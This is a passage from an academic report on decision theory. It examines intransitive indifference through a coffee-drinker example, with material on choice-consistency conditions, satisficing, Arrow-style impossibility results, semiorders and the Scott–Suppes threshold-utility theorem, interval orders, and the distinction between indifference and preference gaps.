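Redescribing the outcomes also doesn't help the coffee drinker satisfy β. It would remove the violation only if cup c counted as a different outcome when a is also available. A drinker who cares only about taste has no reason to make that distinction, because c tastes the same either way. Anyone who wants to defend the drinker therefore has to argue that violating β can be rational.

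The indirect comparison described above also lets Gustafsson answer an objection to the principle itself. If rationality required indifference between cups that taste alike, a would count as the same outcome as b, and b as the same outcome as c. Since identity is transitive, a would then be the same outcome as c, although the drinker may rationally prefer a to c. But the drinker can distinguish b from c by comparing each with a, so rationality doesn't require indifference between them. It might still permit indifference, which is all a defender of the drinker needs.

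### Satisficing

Other agents violate α because of limits on what they can notice or work out. The economist Herbert Simon called their behaviour satisficing, meaning that they choose an option that meets some standard but may not be the best. He thought real decision makers could not choose optimally because their abilities are limited and their surroundings are complex.

Tyson models this with a utility function and a threshold that may change with the menu. An option is permissible if its utility is at least the menu's threshold. In his example, the options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the agent notices only that w is worse than the others, and may choose x, y or z. Without w, the choice is simpler, so the agent notices that z is better than x and y, and may choose only z. This violates α, because x and y are permissible from the larger menu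 but not from the smaller one.

The agent's choices nevertheless satisfy β+, and hence β and γ. Tyson assumes that if an agent notices a preference on a large menu, it also notices it on any smaller menu that contains both options. Tyson, and later Brandt and Dong, show that an agent satisfies γ exactly when it maximises an acyclic set of noticed preferences on each menu and these sets meet Tyson's assumption. *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion* (Tyson, 2007) accordingly describes moving from optimising to satisficing as equivalent to giving up contraction consistency.

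The satisficer chooses transitively from pairs and satisfies β, but violates α on larger menus, while the coffee drinker satisfies α and violates β. Both overlook differences, but the satisficer overlooks more of them as the menu grows, whereas the drinker tastes sugar equally well on every menu.

Satisficing shows that violating α can be a reasonable way to cope with limited time or attention, but α could still be an ideal. With more time or attention, the agent in Tyson's example would choose z from all four options, and its choices would then satisfy α. Tyson's model also doesn't cover all of Sen's examples. It assumes that a preference the agent notices in one menu persists when the menu shrinks, but Sen's visitor objects to staying for tea only when cocaine is on the menu.

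### Majority cycles among criteria

Social choice theorists had a different reason for doubting the conditions, which was that groups can't easily satisfy them. The same problem arises for one agent with several criteria if we treat each criterion as a voter. Suppose a customer who can taste every lump wants coffee that is sweet, hot and cheap, and has these cups to choose from:

| Cup | Sugar | Temperature | Price |
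|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 lumps | 60 °C | £2.20 |
| b | 2 lumps | 80 °C | £2.40 |
| c | 1 lump | 70 °C | £2.00 |

From best to worst, the cups rank a, b, c on sweetness; b, c, a on temperature; and c, a, b on price. If the customer prefers whichever of two cups is better on more criteria, a beats b on sweetness and price, b beats c on sweetness and temperature, and c beats a on temperature and price. Each criterion gives a transitive ranking, but the customer's overall preferences form a cycle.

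Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority rule. Take a finite number of people and at least three options, and suppose that a rule turns the people's rankings, whatever they are, into a complete and transitive group preference. Arrow also required the following:

- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

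The only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that the group always shares one particular person's strict preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

According to Brandl and Brandt, Douglas Blair and Robert Pollak called transitivity probably the least defensible of Arrow's conditions, and theorists from Sen onwards tried to weaken it. If the group's preferences need only be quasi-transitive, the group can avoid a dictator by strictly preferring x to y only when everyone does, and being indifferent otherwise. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions then creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they all agree, and each of whom can prevent the group from strictly preferring y to x by strictly preferring x to y. If the oligarchy is small, most people have no say. If it includes everyone, one person's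 objection is enough to leave the group indifferent.

An oligarchy of two can produce the coffee drinker's preferences. Suppose one member ranks the cups a, c, b and the other ranks them b, a, c. Both prefer a to c, so the group does too. They disagree about whether b is better than a and whether it is better than c, so the group is indifferent between b and each of the other cups.

### Whether semiorders avoid dictatorship

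The drinker's preferences form a semiorder, which is a stronger condition than quasi-transitivity and a weaker one than full transitivity. Requiring only a semiorder also allows oligarchies when there are three options, because every quasi-transitive preference over three options is a semiorder. With four or more options it rules them out, because Arrow's conclusion extends to semiorders, as Julian Blau and, separately, Blair and Pollak showed in 1979.

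The result follows from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose the oligarchy has at least two members, and one ranks four options z, w, x, y, from best to worst, while all the others rank them x, y, z, w. Every member prefers x to y and z to w, so the group does too (x P y and z P w). The members disagree about y and z, so the group is indifferent between them.

If the group's preferences form a semiorder, they have a utility function u and a threshold t. Then x P y gives u(x) > u(y) + t, y I z gives u(y) + t ≥ u(z), and z P w gives u(z) > u(w) + t. It follows that u(x) > u(w) + t, so the group must prefer x to w. But the first member prefers w to x and can block that preference. The oligarchy therefore can't have two members, so its only member is a dictator.

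Two sources of intransitive indifference can produce the same preferences over three cups but different patterns over four. If a person can't taste small differences, their preferences form a semiorder however many cups there are. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another only when all its criteria agree can have preferences over four options that no fixed threshold could produce.

### Vetoes under acyclicity

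For a group, even acyclicity often leads to vetoes. In 1977, Blau and Rajat Deb published a theorem about rules that satisfy Arrow's independence condition, treat all options alike, and never make an option do worse because someone comes to like it more. If such a rule always gives the group acyclic preferences, and there are at least as many options as people, then somebody has a veto.

To see why, suppose that nobody has a veto. Then whenever all but one person prefer one option to another, the group does too, even if the remaining person disagrees. Suppose there are n people and n options. Person 1 ranks the options 2, 3, and so on up to n, and then 1. Person 2 starts at option 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and the pattern continues until person n, who ranks them from 1 to n. Everyone except person 1 prefers option 1 to option 2, everyone except person 2 prefers option 2 to option 3, and so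 on, until everyone except person n prefers option n to option 1. The group's preferences are therefore cyclic. With three people, this is the majority cycle over the cups.

Whether a cycle can arise depends on the number of options. Suppose that an agent uses four criteria and prefers one option to another when at least three of them favour it. No criterion has a veto, yet with three options there can't be a cycle. A cycle would need at least nine votes, three for each of its three preferences. Each criterion can support at most two of those preferences, since its own ranking has no cycle, so the four criteria supply at most eight votes. With four options, the construction above gives a cycle. Weaker requirements can thus sometimes be met without giving any criterion a veto, though Brandl and Brandt quote Sen's verdict from 1995 that arbitrary power persists in one form or another as long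 as the group's preferences must have some regularity.

### Why α gets the blame

When majorities decide every pair, α limits which options may be permissible from a larger menu, and in a majority cycle it rules out every option. The expansion conditions, by contrast, only require certain options to be permissible, so a group can always satisfy them by permitting more.

Brandt and Dong therefore mainly blame α for the impossibility results. They consider γ and even β+ (which the top cycle satisfies) much less harmful. Brandt and Harrenstein add that even much weaker versions of α lead to results similar to Arrow's, while several reasonable rules satisfy γ.

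One such rule is split cycle, which ignores the narrowest majorities in each cycle and permits every option that is then unbeaten. When the 100 delegates choose among only the first three budget proposals, the majority for proposal 1 over proposal 2 is wider than those for 2 over 3 and for 3 over 1. The rule ignores the two narrow majorities, so proposals 1 and 3 are permissible. If proposal 2 is withdrawn, there is no longer a cycle, and only proposal 3 is permissible. The delegates satisfy γ but violate α, because proposal 1 is permissible from the larger menu and not from the smaller one.

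### From groups to single agents

These results are a reason to excuse committees from α, but a much weaker reason to excuse a single agent weighing its own criteria. Majority rule and Arrow's independence condition use only rankings. The coffee customer also knows how much sweeter, hotter or cheaper each cup is, and may be able to compare those differences. Suppose one lump of sugar matters as much to the customer as 20 degrees or 20 pence. Compared with c, cup a has two more lumps but is 10 degrees cooler and costs 20 pence more, which makes it better by the equivalent of half a lump. Cup b has one more lump than c and is 10 degrees hotter, but costs 40 pence more, which makes it worse by half a lump. The customer therefore ranks a first, c second and b third, with no cycle.

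The comparison across criteria is essential. Brandl and Brandt report that Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended Arrow's conclusion to people who maximise expected utility, provided that there are at least four options. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another on their own scale therefore isn't enough to avoid that conclusion. Independence is far less restrictive when the scales can be compared. Like a committee, an agent whose criteria have no common measure can't have transitive preferences that respect Pareto and independence unless one criterion always prevails.

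Even then, the consequences are worse for a committee than for an agent with several criteria. A dictator in a committee is unfair to the other members, but a criterion has no claim to fair treatment. A patient choosing between medicines may reasonably let safety always override cost, or give safety a veto. Arrow's theorem therefore shows neither that transitive preferences are irrational for an agent with several criteria nor that such an agent must have them.

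## How does a utility function with a threshold represent intransitive indifference?

Semiorders began as a model of a single person who can't notice small differences. According to Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, the economist W. E. Armstrong was one of the first to argue, in 1939, that indifference is not always transitive. Luce (1956) developed the formal theory in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Economists usually assumed transitive indifference, which let them group equally good options into classes and draw these as indifference curves. Luce started from the objection that people can't tell apart any two utilities, however close, as this assumption requires.

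Psychologists already called this limit the "just noticeable difference", a term Gustav Fechner used in 1860 for the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can recognise. Fechner's notion is statistical, since a person may notice a small difference on one trial and miss it on the next. Luce wanted a version without probabilities, in which a person always notices a given difference or never does. His own example is like the 1,000 cups of coffee described earlier, but with 401 cups, in which the sugar rises from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

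### The axioms and the patterns they exclude

Luce's axioms described strict preference and indifference together. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified them to three axioms about strict preference alone. A strict preference P is a semiorder if, for all options x, y, z and w:

1. It is not the case that x P x.
2. If x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y.
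3. If x P y and y P z, then x P w or w P z.

Scott and Suppes call an agent indifferent between two options whenever it strictly prefers neither. For an agent with complete preferences, such as the coffee drinker, this matches the sense of indifference used so far.

The first two axioms make strict preference transitive. Suppose x P y and y P w. By the second axiom, x P w or y P y. The first axiom excludes y P y, so x P w.

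The second axiom also excludes having a strict preference within each of two pairs of options but none across the pairs. Someone would have this pattern if they preferred sweet coffee to bitter coffee and strong tea to weak tea, but had no strict preference between either coffee and either tea. The third axiom excludes strictly preferring one option to a second, and the second to a third, while being indifferent between a fourth option and each of the three. For example, someone might prefer coffee with five lumps of sugar to coffee with three, and three lumps to one, but be indifferent between a cup of tea and each of these coffees.

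A fixed threshold t rules out both patterns. Suppose that x P y and z P w, so that u(x) − u(y) and u(z) − u(w) are both greater than t. Their sum is greater than 2t, and it equals the sum of u(x) − u(w) and u(z) − u(y). At least one of these last two differences must exceed t, so x P w or z P y. If x P y and y P z, then u(x) is more than 2t above u(z), so no fourth option can be within t of both x and z.

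Scott and Suppes point out that one can test whether preferences over a finite set form a semiorder by checking the options four at a time. Ten options give 210 groups of four, and if the preferences within every group form a semiorder, so do the preferences over all ten.

### The hidden ranking

As Gustafsson notes, the coffee drinker can tell b from c by comparing each with a. The drinker can also tell a from b by comparing each with c, because they prefer a to c but don't prefer b to c. These indirect comparisons rank a above b and b above c.

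Scott and Suppes define such a ranking for any semiorder. Say that x beats y when the agent strictly prefers x to y. Then x ranks at least as high as y when everything that beats x also beats y, and x beats everything that y beats. This hidden ranking is transitive. If everything that beats x also beats y, and everything that beats y also beats z, then everything that beats x also beats z. The same reasoning applies to the options that each one beats.

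The ranking is also complete, and the two forbidden patterns are exactly what could prevent this. Suppose that x doesn't rank at least as high as y, nor y at least as high as x. There are two ways in which this could happen:

- Some option z beats x but not y, and some option w beats y but not x. Then z P x and w P y are two chains with no strict preference across them of the kind that the second axiom requires. The same problem arises if x and y each beat something that the other doesn't.
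- Some option z beats x but not y, and x beats some option w that y doesn't beat. Then z, x and w form a chain of three, but z doesn't beat y and y doesn't beat w, contrary to the third axiom. The same argument applies with x and y exchanged.

So an agent whose preferences form a semiorder can always work out a complete and transitive ranking from its strict preferences, without sharper senses. Adopting the ranking would not reverse any strict preference, because x ranks above y whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y.

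Whether two options tie in the ranking depends on which other options exist. Without cup c, nothing would distinguish a from b, so they would tie. Adding options can break ties but can't reverse an existing ranking as long as the preferences over the larger set are still a semiorder, because whatever distinguished the two options before still does.

The agent may have no reason to use the ranking when choosing. For example, a drinker who cares only about noticeable taste can accept that b ranks above c and still see no reason to choose b over c.

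### The Scott–Suppes theorem

Scott and Suppes proved that a strict preference P on a finite set of options is a semiorder exactly when there are a utility function u and a positive threshold t such that, for all x and y,

x P y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t.

The size of t is only a matter of units, so one can always set it to 1.

Luce had proved a weaker result, in which the threshold may differ from one option to another. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a 1963 survey by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, describes a varying threshold as intuitively more desirable. However, a threshold that varies on one scale may be constant on another. Suppose someone notices extra sugar only when it exceeds a tenth of the amount already in the cup. The threshold in grams rises with the amount already there. But if utility is the logarithm of the amount, the threshold is always log 1.1, because multiplying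 an amount by 1.1 adds log 1.1 to its logarithm.

We have already seen that a fixed threshold satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, Scott and Suppes assign utilities by working up the hidden ranking. They treat options that tie in the ranking as one option and number the rest from the lowest, x₀, upwards. The threshold is 1, and each option xᵢ receives its utility by one of two rules:

- If xᵢ is indifferent to x₀, then u(xᵢ) = i/(i + 1).
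- Otherwise, let xⱼ be the lowest option to which xᵢ is indifferent, so that xᵢ beats the option just below it, xⱼ₋₁. Then u(xᵢ) = [i/(i + 1)]·u(xⱼ) + [1/(i + 1)]·u(xⱼ₋₁) + 1.

The second rule takes a weighted average of two neighbouring utilities, u(xⱼ₋₁) and u(xⱼ), and adds 1. The result is more than 1 above u(xⱼ₋₁), as it must be because xᵢ beats xⱼ₋₁ and everything below it, and less than 1 above u(xⱼ), as it must be because xᵢ doesn't beat xⱼ or anything between xⱼ and xᵢ. The weight on u(xⱼ) grows with i, so if two options have the same xⱼ, the higher-ranked one gets the higher utility. If xᵢ beats everything below it, xⱼ is xᵢ itself, and solving the equation gives u(xᵢ) = u(xᵢ₋₁) + i + 1.

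For the three cups, x₀ is c, x₁ is b and x₂ is a. The first rule gives u(c) = 0 and u(b) = 1/2. The drinker prefers a to c but not to b, so the second rule gives u(a) = (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(0) + 1 = 4/3. The utility of a exceeds that of c by more than 1, and neither of the other differences exceeds 1.

Other numbers can represent the same preferences. With u(c) = 0 and a threshold of 1, u(b) can be anything above 0 and up to 1, and u(a) can be anything above 1 and up to 1 + u(b). Every solution puts b strictly between the other two cups, as the hidden ranking does, but b can be much closer to one than to the other. The preferences therefore determine the order of the cups but only loosely limit the distances between them. *Basic Measurement Theory* says that there seems to be no simple account of how the possible utility functions for a semiorder are related.

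### Choosing within the threshold of the best

From here on, the cups have utilities u(a) = 1.2, u(b) = 0.6 and u(c) = 0, and the threshold is 1. Each lump of sugar adds 0.6, so the drinker notices a difference of two lumps (1.2) but not of one.

Under the Maximization Rule, an option is permissible when no option on the menu exceeds its utility by more than 1. It is enough to compare each option with the best one, so

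C(A) = {x in A : u(x) ≥ (highest utility in A) − 1}.

The agent may choose the best option and anything within the threshold of it. This gives a cut-off for every menu:

| Menu | Highest utility | Cut-off | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1.2 | 0.2 | a, b |
| {b, c} | 0.6 | −0.4 | b, c |
| {a, c} | 1.2 | 0.2 | a |
| {a, b, c} | 1.2 | 0.2 | a, b |

These are the drinker's choices from the start of the report. They violate β because adding a to {b, c} raises the cut-off from −0.4 to 0.2, which lies between the utilities of c and b.

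The formula also explains why threshold agents satisfy α. Removing options can lower the cut-off or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so any remaining option that was permissible before is still permissible. Tyson's satisficer also has a cut-off for each menu, but it violates α because its cut-off rises when it no longer has to consider the worst option.

If the utilities measure something the drinker cares about, a single choice can leave the drinker at most 1 unit of utility worse off than the best cup on the menu would.

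### Infinite sets of options

On an infinite set, preferences can satisfy all three axioms and still have no utility function with a fixed threshold t. Suppose a drinker can taste every lump of sugar and always wants another, but prefers champagne to coffee with any number of lumps. This is a complete ranking without ties, so it is a semiorder. Each lump must add more than t to the utility of the coffee, so that utility grows without limit and no number is large enough to be the utility of champagne.

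Without the champagne, we can give coffee with n lumps a utility of 2n and use a threshold of 1. Scott and Suppes note that their proof extends to infinite sets if the hidden ranking has the same form as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the example, champagne comes after infinitely many cups, so the ranking doesn't have this form.

The same thing happens when an agent can notice arbitrarily small differences in a continuous quantity. Such an agent, if it prefers more water to less, has transitive preferences and an ordinary utility function, the amount of water. But if each noticeable step added more than t, two litres would need an infinite utility, because there are infinitely many amounts between one litre and two.

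Since menus are finite, a utility function with a threshold of 1 exists for the options on each menu, but there may be no single function that works for all menus. *Basic Measurement Theory* left open how much one can prove about infinite semiorders, and mathematicians worked on the question for decades. *Semiorders and thresholds of utility discrimination* (Induráin and Candeal, 2011) presented a solution to which semiorders can be represented with a fixed threshold.

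### Thresholds and lotteries

Expected utility theory has an infinite set of options, because one can mix any two outcomes in infinitely many proportions. Here a semiorder with intransitive indifference also conflicts with independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity* (Koida, 2021) cites a 1968 result by the mathematician Peter Fishburn that if an agent's preferences over lotteries form a semiorder and satisfy independence, then its indifference is transitive.

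The coffee drinker's preferences show why. Let m be a coin toss between a and c. The drinker prefers a to c, so independence requires the drinker to prefer a to m, which replaces half the chance of a with a chance of c. By the same reasoning, the drinker must prefer m to c. The third semiorder axiom applies to this chain of three, so the drinker must also prefer a to b or b to c, but the drinker is indifferent in both cases.

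So a drinker whose preferences over lotteries form a semiorder has to violate independence as well as transitivity. Suppose the drinker applies the threshold of 1 to expected utilities. The drinker prefers cup a to cup c because a is 1.2 better. But a coin toss between a and tea is only 0.6 better than a coin toss between c and tea, whatever the utility of tea, so the drinker is indifferent between the two coin tosses. Mixing both cups with a third option shrinks the difference between them to below the threshold.

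Koida proposes a weaker axiom, irresolute independence, for agents like this one. It allows mixing to turn a strict preference into indifference, but not the reverse. A defence of the drinker's rationality must therefore also address independence if it is to cover choices under risk.

### Interval orders

If we drop the third axiom and keep the first two, the threshold may vary between options in ways that no change of scale can remove. Koida describes the resulting model, which Fishburn studied in 1970. An agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ(y), where δ(y) is y's threshold. These preferences are called interval orders because we can assign each option x the interval from u(x) to u(x) + δ(x). The agent prefers one option to another when the first interval lies entirely above the second. In a semiorder on a finite set, all the intervals can have the same length.

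Interval orders allow the chain of three with an indifferent fourth option. Suppose a drinker is choosing among coffees with five, three and one lumps of sugar. If utility rises by 0.6 per lump and the threshold is 1, the coffees' intervals run from 2.4 to 3.4, from 1.2 to 2.2 and from 0 to 1. The fourth option is an unfamiliar herbal tea, which the drinker judges much less precisely, so its interval is wider, from 0.5 to 3. The drinker prefers the sweeter of any two coffees but is indifferent between the tea and each coffee, because the tea's interval overlaps all three of theirs.

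The hidden ranking is inconsistent in this case. The drinker prefers the coffee with five lumps to the coffee with three, but doesn't prefer any drink to the tea, which suggests that the tea ranks above the three-lump coffee. However, the drinker prefers the three-lump coffee to the one-lump coffee and doesn't prefer the tea to any drink, which suggests the opposite. The drinks can still be ranked transitively, by either the lower or the upper ends of their intervals. Both orders agree with all the strict preferences, but they place the tea differently, and nothing in the preferences favours one order over the other.

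An agent with several criteria may not even have an interval order. Koida gives the example of someone who prefers a slightly larger sum of money to a smaller one but is indifferent between each sum and a gamble. Suppose this person prefers a certain $101 to a certain $100, but is indifferent between each of them and an even chance of $50 or $200. A fixed threshold can represent these three preferences, but only if a difference of one dollar exceeds the threshold. Now add a second gamble that pays one dollar more than the first whatever happens. The person prefers it to the first gamble, because it is better in every case, but may still be indifferent between it and either certain sum. If so, the person has a strict preference between the two sums and between the two gambles, but none between any sum and any gamble. Semiorders and interval orders both exclude this pattern.

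Koida concludes that the threshold should depend on both options the agent compares. He reports that many studies have suggested that intransitive indifference is more likely when the options have conflicting advantages than when one is better in every respect. The three cups of coffee differ in only one respect, so a fixed threshold is enough for them.

### Choice conditions for threshold agents

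The coffee drinker satisfies α, γ and ε+, but so does every agent with quasi-transitive preferences. Several theorists have looked for conditions on choices that only threshold agents satisfy. Jamison and Lau's *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (1973) states necessary and sufficient conditions for a consumer's demand to reveal a semiorder. They published a correction in 1975, and Fishburn also wrote about semiorders and choice functions that year.

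For interval orders, Thomas Schwartz used a condition called PIP-transitivity: if x P y, y I z and z P w, then x P w, where P is strict preference and I is indifference. According to Brandt and Dong, Schwartz thought this condition described some human behaviour more accurately than full transitivity, and that it was equivalent to having a utility function with a threshold that may vary. Given the first semiorder axiom, PIP-transitivity is equivalent to the second. The proof that a group with semiordered preferences has a dictator relied only on this condition, so the group would still have a dictator if its threshold could vary.

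Brandt and Dong add a choice condition that matches PIP-transitivity, which they call γ+. For all menus A and B, it requires that

C(A) ⊆ C(A ∪ B) or C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B).

The axiom γ+ requires that, when two menus are combined, every option that was permissible from one of them, though not necessarily from the other, is still permissible. γ+ provably corresponds to menu-dependent families of PIP-transitive relations, just as β+ corresponds to menu-dependent families of transitive relations. If the agent also satisfies α, a single relation is enough, so α and γ+ together characterise interval orders.

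Threshold agents satisfy γ+ because one of the two menus contains the option with the highest utility in the union. That menu and the union therefore have the same cut-off, so everything permissible from that menu is permissible from the union. This holds even if thresholds vary, because an option is permissible when the upper end of its interval is at least as high as every lower end on the menu.

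Combining {a, c} with {b, c} shows the difference between γ+ and β+. Only a is permissible from {a, c}, and it remains permissible from the full menu. Both b and c are permissible from {b, c}, but of these only b remains permissible from the full menu. This violates β+, but γ+ holds because it is enough for all the permissible options from one of the two menus to remain permissible.

The person who never strictly prefers a coffee to a tea, or a tea to a coffee, satisfies α, γ and ε+ but violates γ+. Both drinks are permissible from a menu of sweet coffee and weak tea, and both are permissible from a menu of bitter coffee and strong tea. When all four drinks are on the menu, only the sweet coffee and the strong tea are permissible, so one permissible drink from each smaller menu, the weak tea and the bitter coffee, is no longer permissible.

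*Quasitransitive Rational Choice* (Lahiri, 1999) gives separate axioms for choices that maximise quasi-transitive preferences, preferences that satisfy the second semiorder axiom, and preferences that satisfy the third. It also discusses a broader class of agents that assign a number to each option and to each menu, and may choose any option whose number is at least as high as the menu's. An agent whose preferences form an interval order belongs to this class. The number for an option is the upper end of its interval, and the number for a menu is the highest lower end among the intervals of its options.

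To identify semiorders, we have to exclude the chain of three with an indifferent fourth option as well. For an agent that satisfies α and γ, choices from pairs determine all other choices, so we can check the third axiom directly on pairs. The types of complete preference on a finite set then line up as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Preferences | Representation of strict preference | Conditions on choices |
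|---|---|---|
| Quasi-transitive | May need more than one ranking | α, γ, ε+ |
| Interval order | u(x) > u(y) + δ(y) | α, γ+ |
| Semiorder | u(x) > u(y) + t | α, γ+, and the third axiom on pairs |
| Transitive | u(x) > u(y) | α, β+ |

The coffee drinker meets every condition in the table except β+.

### How the agent breaks ties

A choice function specifies which cups the drinker may take, but the drinker can take only one. Whether the resulting picks are transitive depends on how the drinker decides among the permissible cups.

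Suppose that the drinker always takes the permissible cup that is highest in the hidden ranking. This is always the sweetest cup, so the drinker's picks rank a over b over c. The same method gives transitive picks for any semiorder, provided that the agent settles ties in the hidden ranking by some fixed order. The highest-ranked option on a menu is always permissible, because any option that beat it would rank above it. The agent therefore picks the highest-ranked option from every menu, as it would if it had no threshold.

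Now suppose that the drinker takes whichever permissible cup has the least sugar. The drinker then picks b from {a, b}, c from {b, c} and a from {a, c}, which is a strict cycle. The cycle arises because the drinker ignores each 0.6 difference in taste in favour of less sugar, but not the combined difference of 1.2.

The drinker can still pick from the full menu, where cups a and b are permissible, and takes b because it has less sugar. The sugar-saving drinker in the first section, by contrast, had strict preferences that left no cup on the full menu permissible. But the tie-breaking drinker's picks violate α, because this drinker takes b from all three cups and c from {b, c}. The choice function satisfies α, so the violation comes only from the rule for picking among permissible cups.

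Most tie-breaking rules don't produce the cycle. The drinker could rank the three cups in six orders for breaking ties, and only c, b, a, which reverses the hidden ranking, produces a cycle. If the drinker ranks them b, c, a, for example, the picks from pairs are b over a, b over c and a over c, which are transitive. If the drinker instead tosses a fair coin for each tie, a cycle occurs only when the tosses pick b over a and c over b, which happens a quarter of the time.

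## Is intransitive indifference a form of indifference or a gap in the preferences?

So far, the coffee drinker has been indifferent between neighbouring cups by stipulation. But the drinker's permissible choices depend only on strict preferences, and the only strict preference among the three cups is a P c. That preference fits two accounts of how the drinker regards cup b:

| | Complete reading | Gap reading |
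|---|---|---|
| a and b | a I b | neither a R b nor b R a |
| b and c | b I c | neither b R c nor c R b |
| a and c | a P c | a P c |
| Completeness | holds | fails |
| Transitivity of weak preference | fails | holds |
| Permissible from {a, b, c} | a, b | a, b |

On the gap reading, the drinker weakly prefers a to c and each cup to itself, and has no other weak preferences. No chain of these preferences can violate transitivity.

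If R is transitive, the drinker's preferences must have a gap between a and b and another between b and c. Suppose the drinker were indifferent between a and b. Then b R a and a R c, so b R c by transitivity. Since the drinker doesn't strictly prefer b to c, c R b also holds. But c R b and b R a give c R a, which contradicts a P c. Indifference between b and c leads to the same contradiction.

The permissible cups are therefore the same on every menu, and on both readings the drinker satisfies α, γ and ε+ and violates β.

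### The souring test

Gustafsson himself raises the worry that if indifference and gaps permit the same choices, the difference between them may be merely verbal. If an agent satisfies expected utility theory, replacing all its indifference with gaps makes it no easier to exploit. So unless indifference and gaps differ in some other way, completeness has no practical content.

Gustafsson uses sourings to distinguish indifference from a preference gap. A souring of an option is a version that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as the same cup of coffee at a higher price. He stipulates that an agent with no strict preference between two options is indifferent if every souring of either one would make it strictly prefer the other, and has a gap if some sourings would not. Thornley uses the same test, and also counts it as a gap when a small improvement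 to one option fails to produce a strict preference.

To apply the test, suppose that the drinker also cares about money, and measure charges on the same scale as taste. Let a⁻ be cup a with a charge worth 0.1, which lowers its value from 1.2 to 1.1. The drinker strictly prefers a to a⁻, because they are the same coffee and a is cheaper. This is compatible with the threshold, which limits only what the drinker can taste. Suppose that the drinker still needs a difference of more than 1 to have a strict preference between different coffees. Cup a exceeds b by 0.6 and a⁻ exceeds b by 0.5, so the drinker has no strict preference between b and either of them. By the souring test, the drinker has a gap between a and b.

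Much larger charges would make no difference either, because the drinker strictly prefers b only once the charge on a exceeds 1.6, and strictly prefers a only once a charge on b exceeds 0.4. In his argument for completeness, Gustafsson assumes that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other, because whatever makes the comparison perplexing should affect both sides. The drinker's gap between a and b meets this condition, although the two limits are unequal. The condition fails only for options that differ by exactly the threshold, where any charge on the worse option produces a strict preference but a charge of up to 2 on the better one does not.

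The preferences over a, a⁻ and b have the same form as an example that the philosopher Ruth Chang uses against completeness. Someone tastes a coffee and a tea and judges neither to taste better. A slightly improved coffee tastes better to them than the original, but no better than the tea. If the original coffee and the tea were equally good, the improved coffee would be better than the tea. So the person isn't indifferent between the original coffee and the tea, even though they prefer neither.

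The three original cups already have this form. Cup c is the same coffee as cup a and differs only in tasting worse, so it is a souring of a. The drinker has no strict preference between a and b, or between b and c. We can therefore reach the verdict without a charge, though adding one shows that even tiny sourings leave the comparison unresolved.

A different drinker could treat cups that taste alike as exactly tied and always prefer the cheaper one. Any charge would then break the tie between a and b, as indifference requires. But this drinker strictly prefers b to a⁻, because they taste alike and b is free, and strictly prefers a⁻ to c, because it tastes noticeably better and costs little. The drinker is still indifferent between b and c when both are free, so strict preference is no longer transitive. If b costs 0.05, the preferences even form a cycle, because the drinker prefers b at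 that price to a⁻, a⁻ to c, and c to b at that price. Gustafsson derives cycles from indifference in this way in his argument for transitivity.

The same holds for any agent with quasi-transitive preferences that strictly prefers a to c, has no strict preference involving b, and would still strictly prefer a to c after some small charge on a. If that charge made the agent strictly prefer b to a, transitivity of strict preference would require it to strictly prefer b to c, which it does not. The agent can therefore avoid the contradiction only if it still has no strict preference between a and b after the charge.

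### Tests based on choices

Economists have tried to tell indifference from indecision, their usual word for a gap, by observing an agent's choices. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue, against a common belief, that the preferences revealed by choices need not be complete. They replace the weak axiom of revealed preference, which the drinker violates, with a less demanding one, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. In *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, Lombardi (2007) connects this axiom with the condition that nothing on the menu dominates a permissible option and each impermissible option is dominated by a permissible one.

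The drinker meets this condition, since c is the only cup that is ever impermissible, and whenever it is, a is permissible and dominates it. For choices from every finite menu, meeting the condition is equivalent to maximising quasi-transitive preferences. If x dominates y and y dominates z, only x can be permissible from {x, y, z}, so x must dominate z too. The agents who meet the condition are therefore the same ones who satisfy α, γ and ε+ together.

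Under this weaker axiom, a violation of β can be evidence of indecision. The drinker violates β because adding a to {b, c} rules out c but not b, and this suggests that the drinker doesn't rank b and c equally. Similarly, c is permissible alongside b but not alongside a, which suggests that the drinker doesn't rank a and b equally either. An observer who reasons this way concludes that the drinker is undecided between b and c and between a and b.

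Mandler's *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025) applies a similar idea to strict preferences. Under its definition, an agent is indifferent between two options only if every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other. This is also the condition for a tie in the hidden ranking of a semiorder. The drinker's hidden ranking has no ties, so by this definition the drinker isn't indifferent between any two of the cups. With enough cups, only those with the same amount of sugar would meet the condition, which illustrates Mandler's claim that indifference nearly disappears once preferences may be incomplete.

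According to Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, no single choice can distinguish indifference from a gap in the preferences, but a sequence of trades can. An agent that trades only between options it is indifferent between never ends up with something worse than it started with, whereas an agent that trades across gaps can. The drinker might swap a for b and then b for c without ever acting against a strict preference, and would end up with a worse cup. *Randomization vs. Selection*, a 2010 paper by the economist Eric Danan, similarly argues that randomising between indifferent options is harmless, but that doing it systematically between noncomparable options can lose money. A drinker who tosses a fair coin over each swap ends up with c a quarter of the time, and can avoid this by deliberately keeping the sweeter cup.

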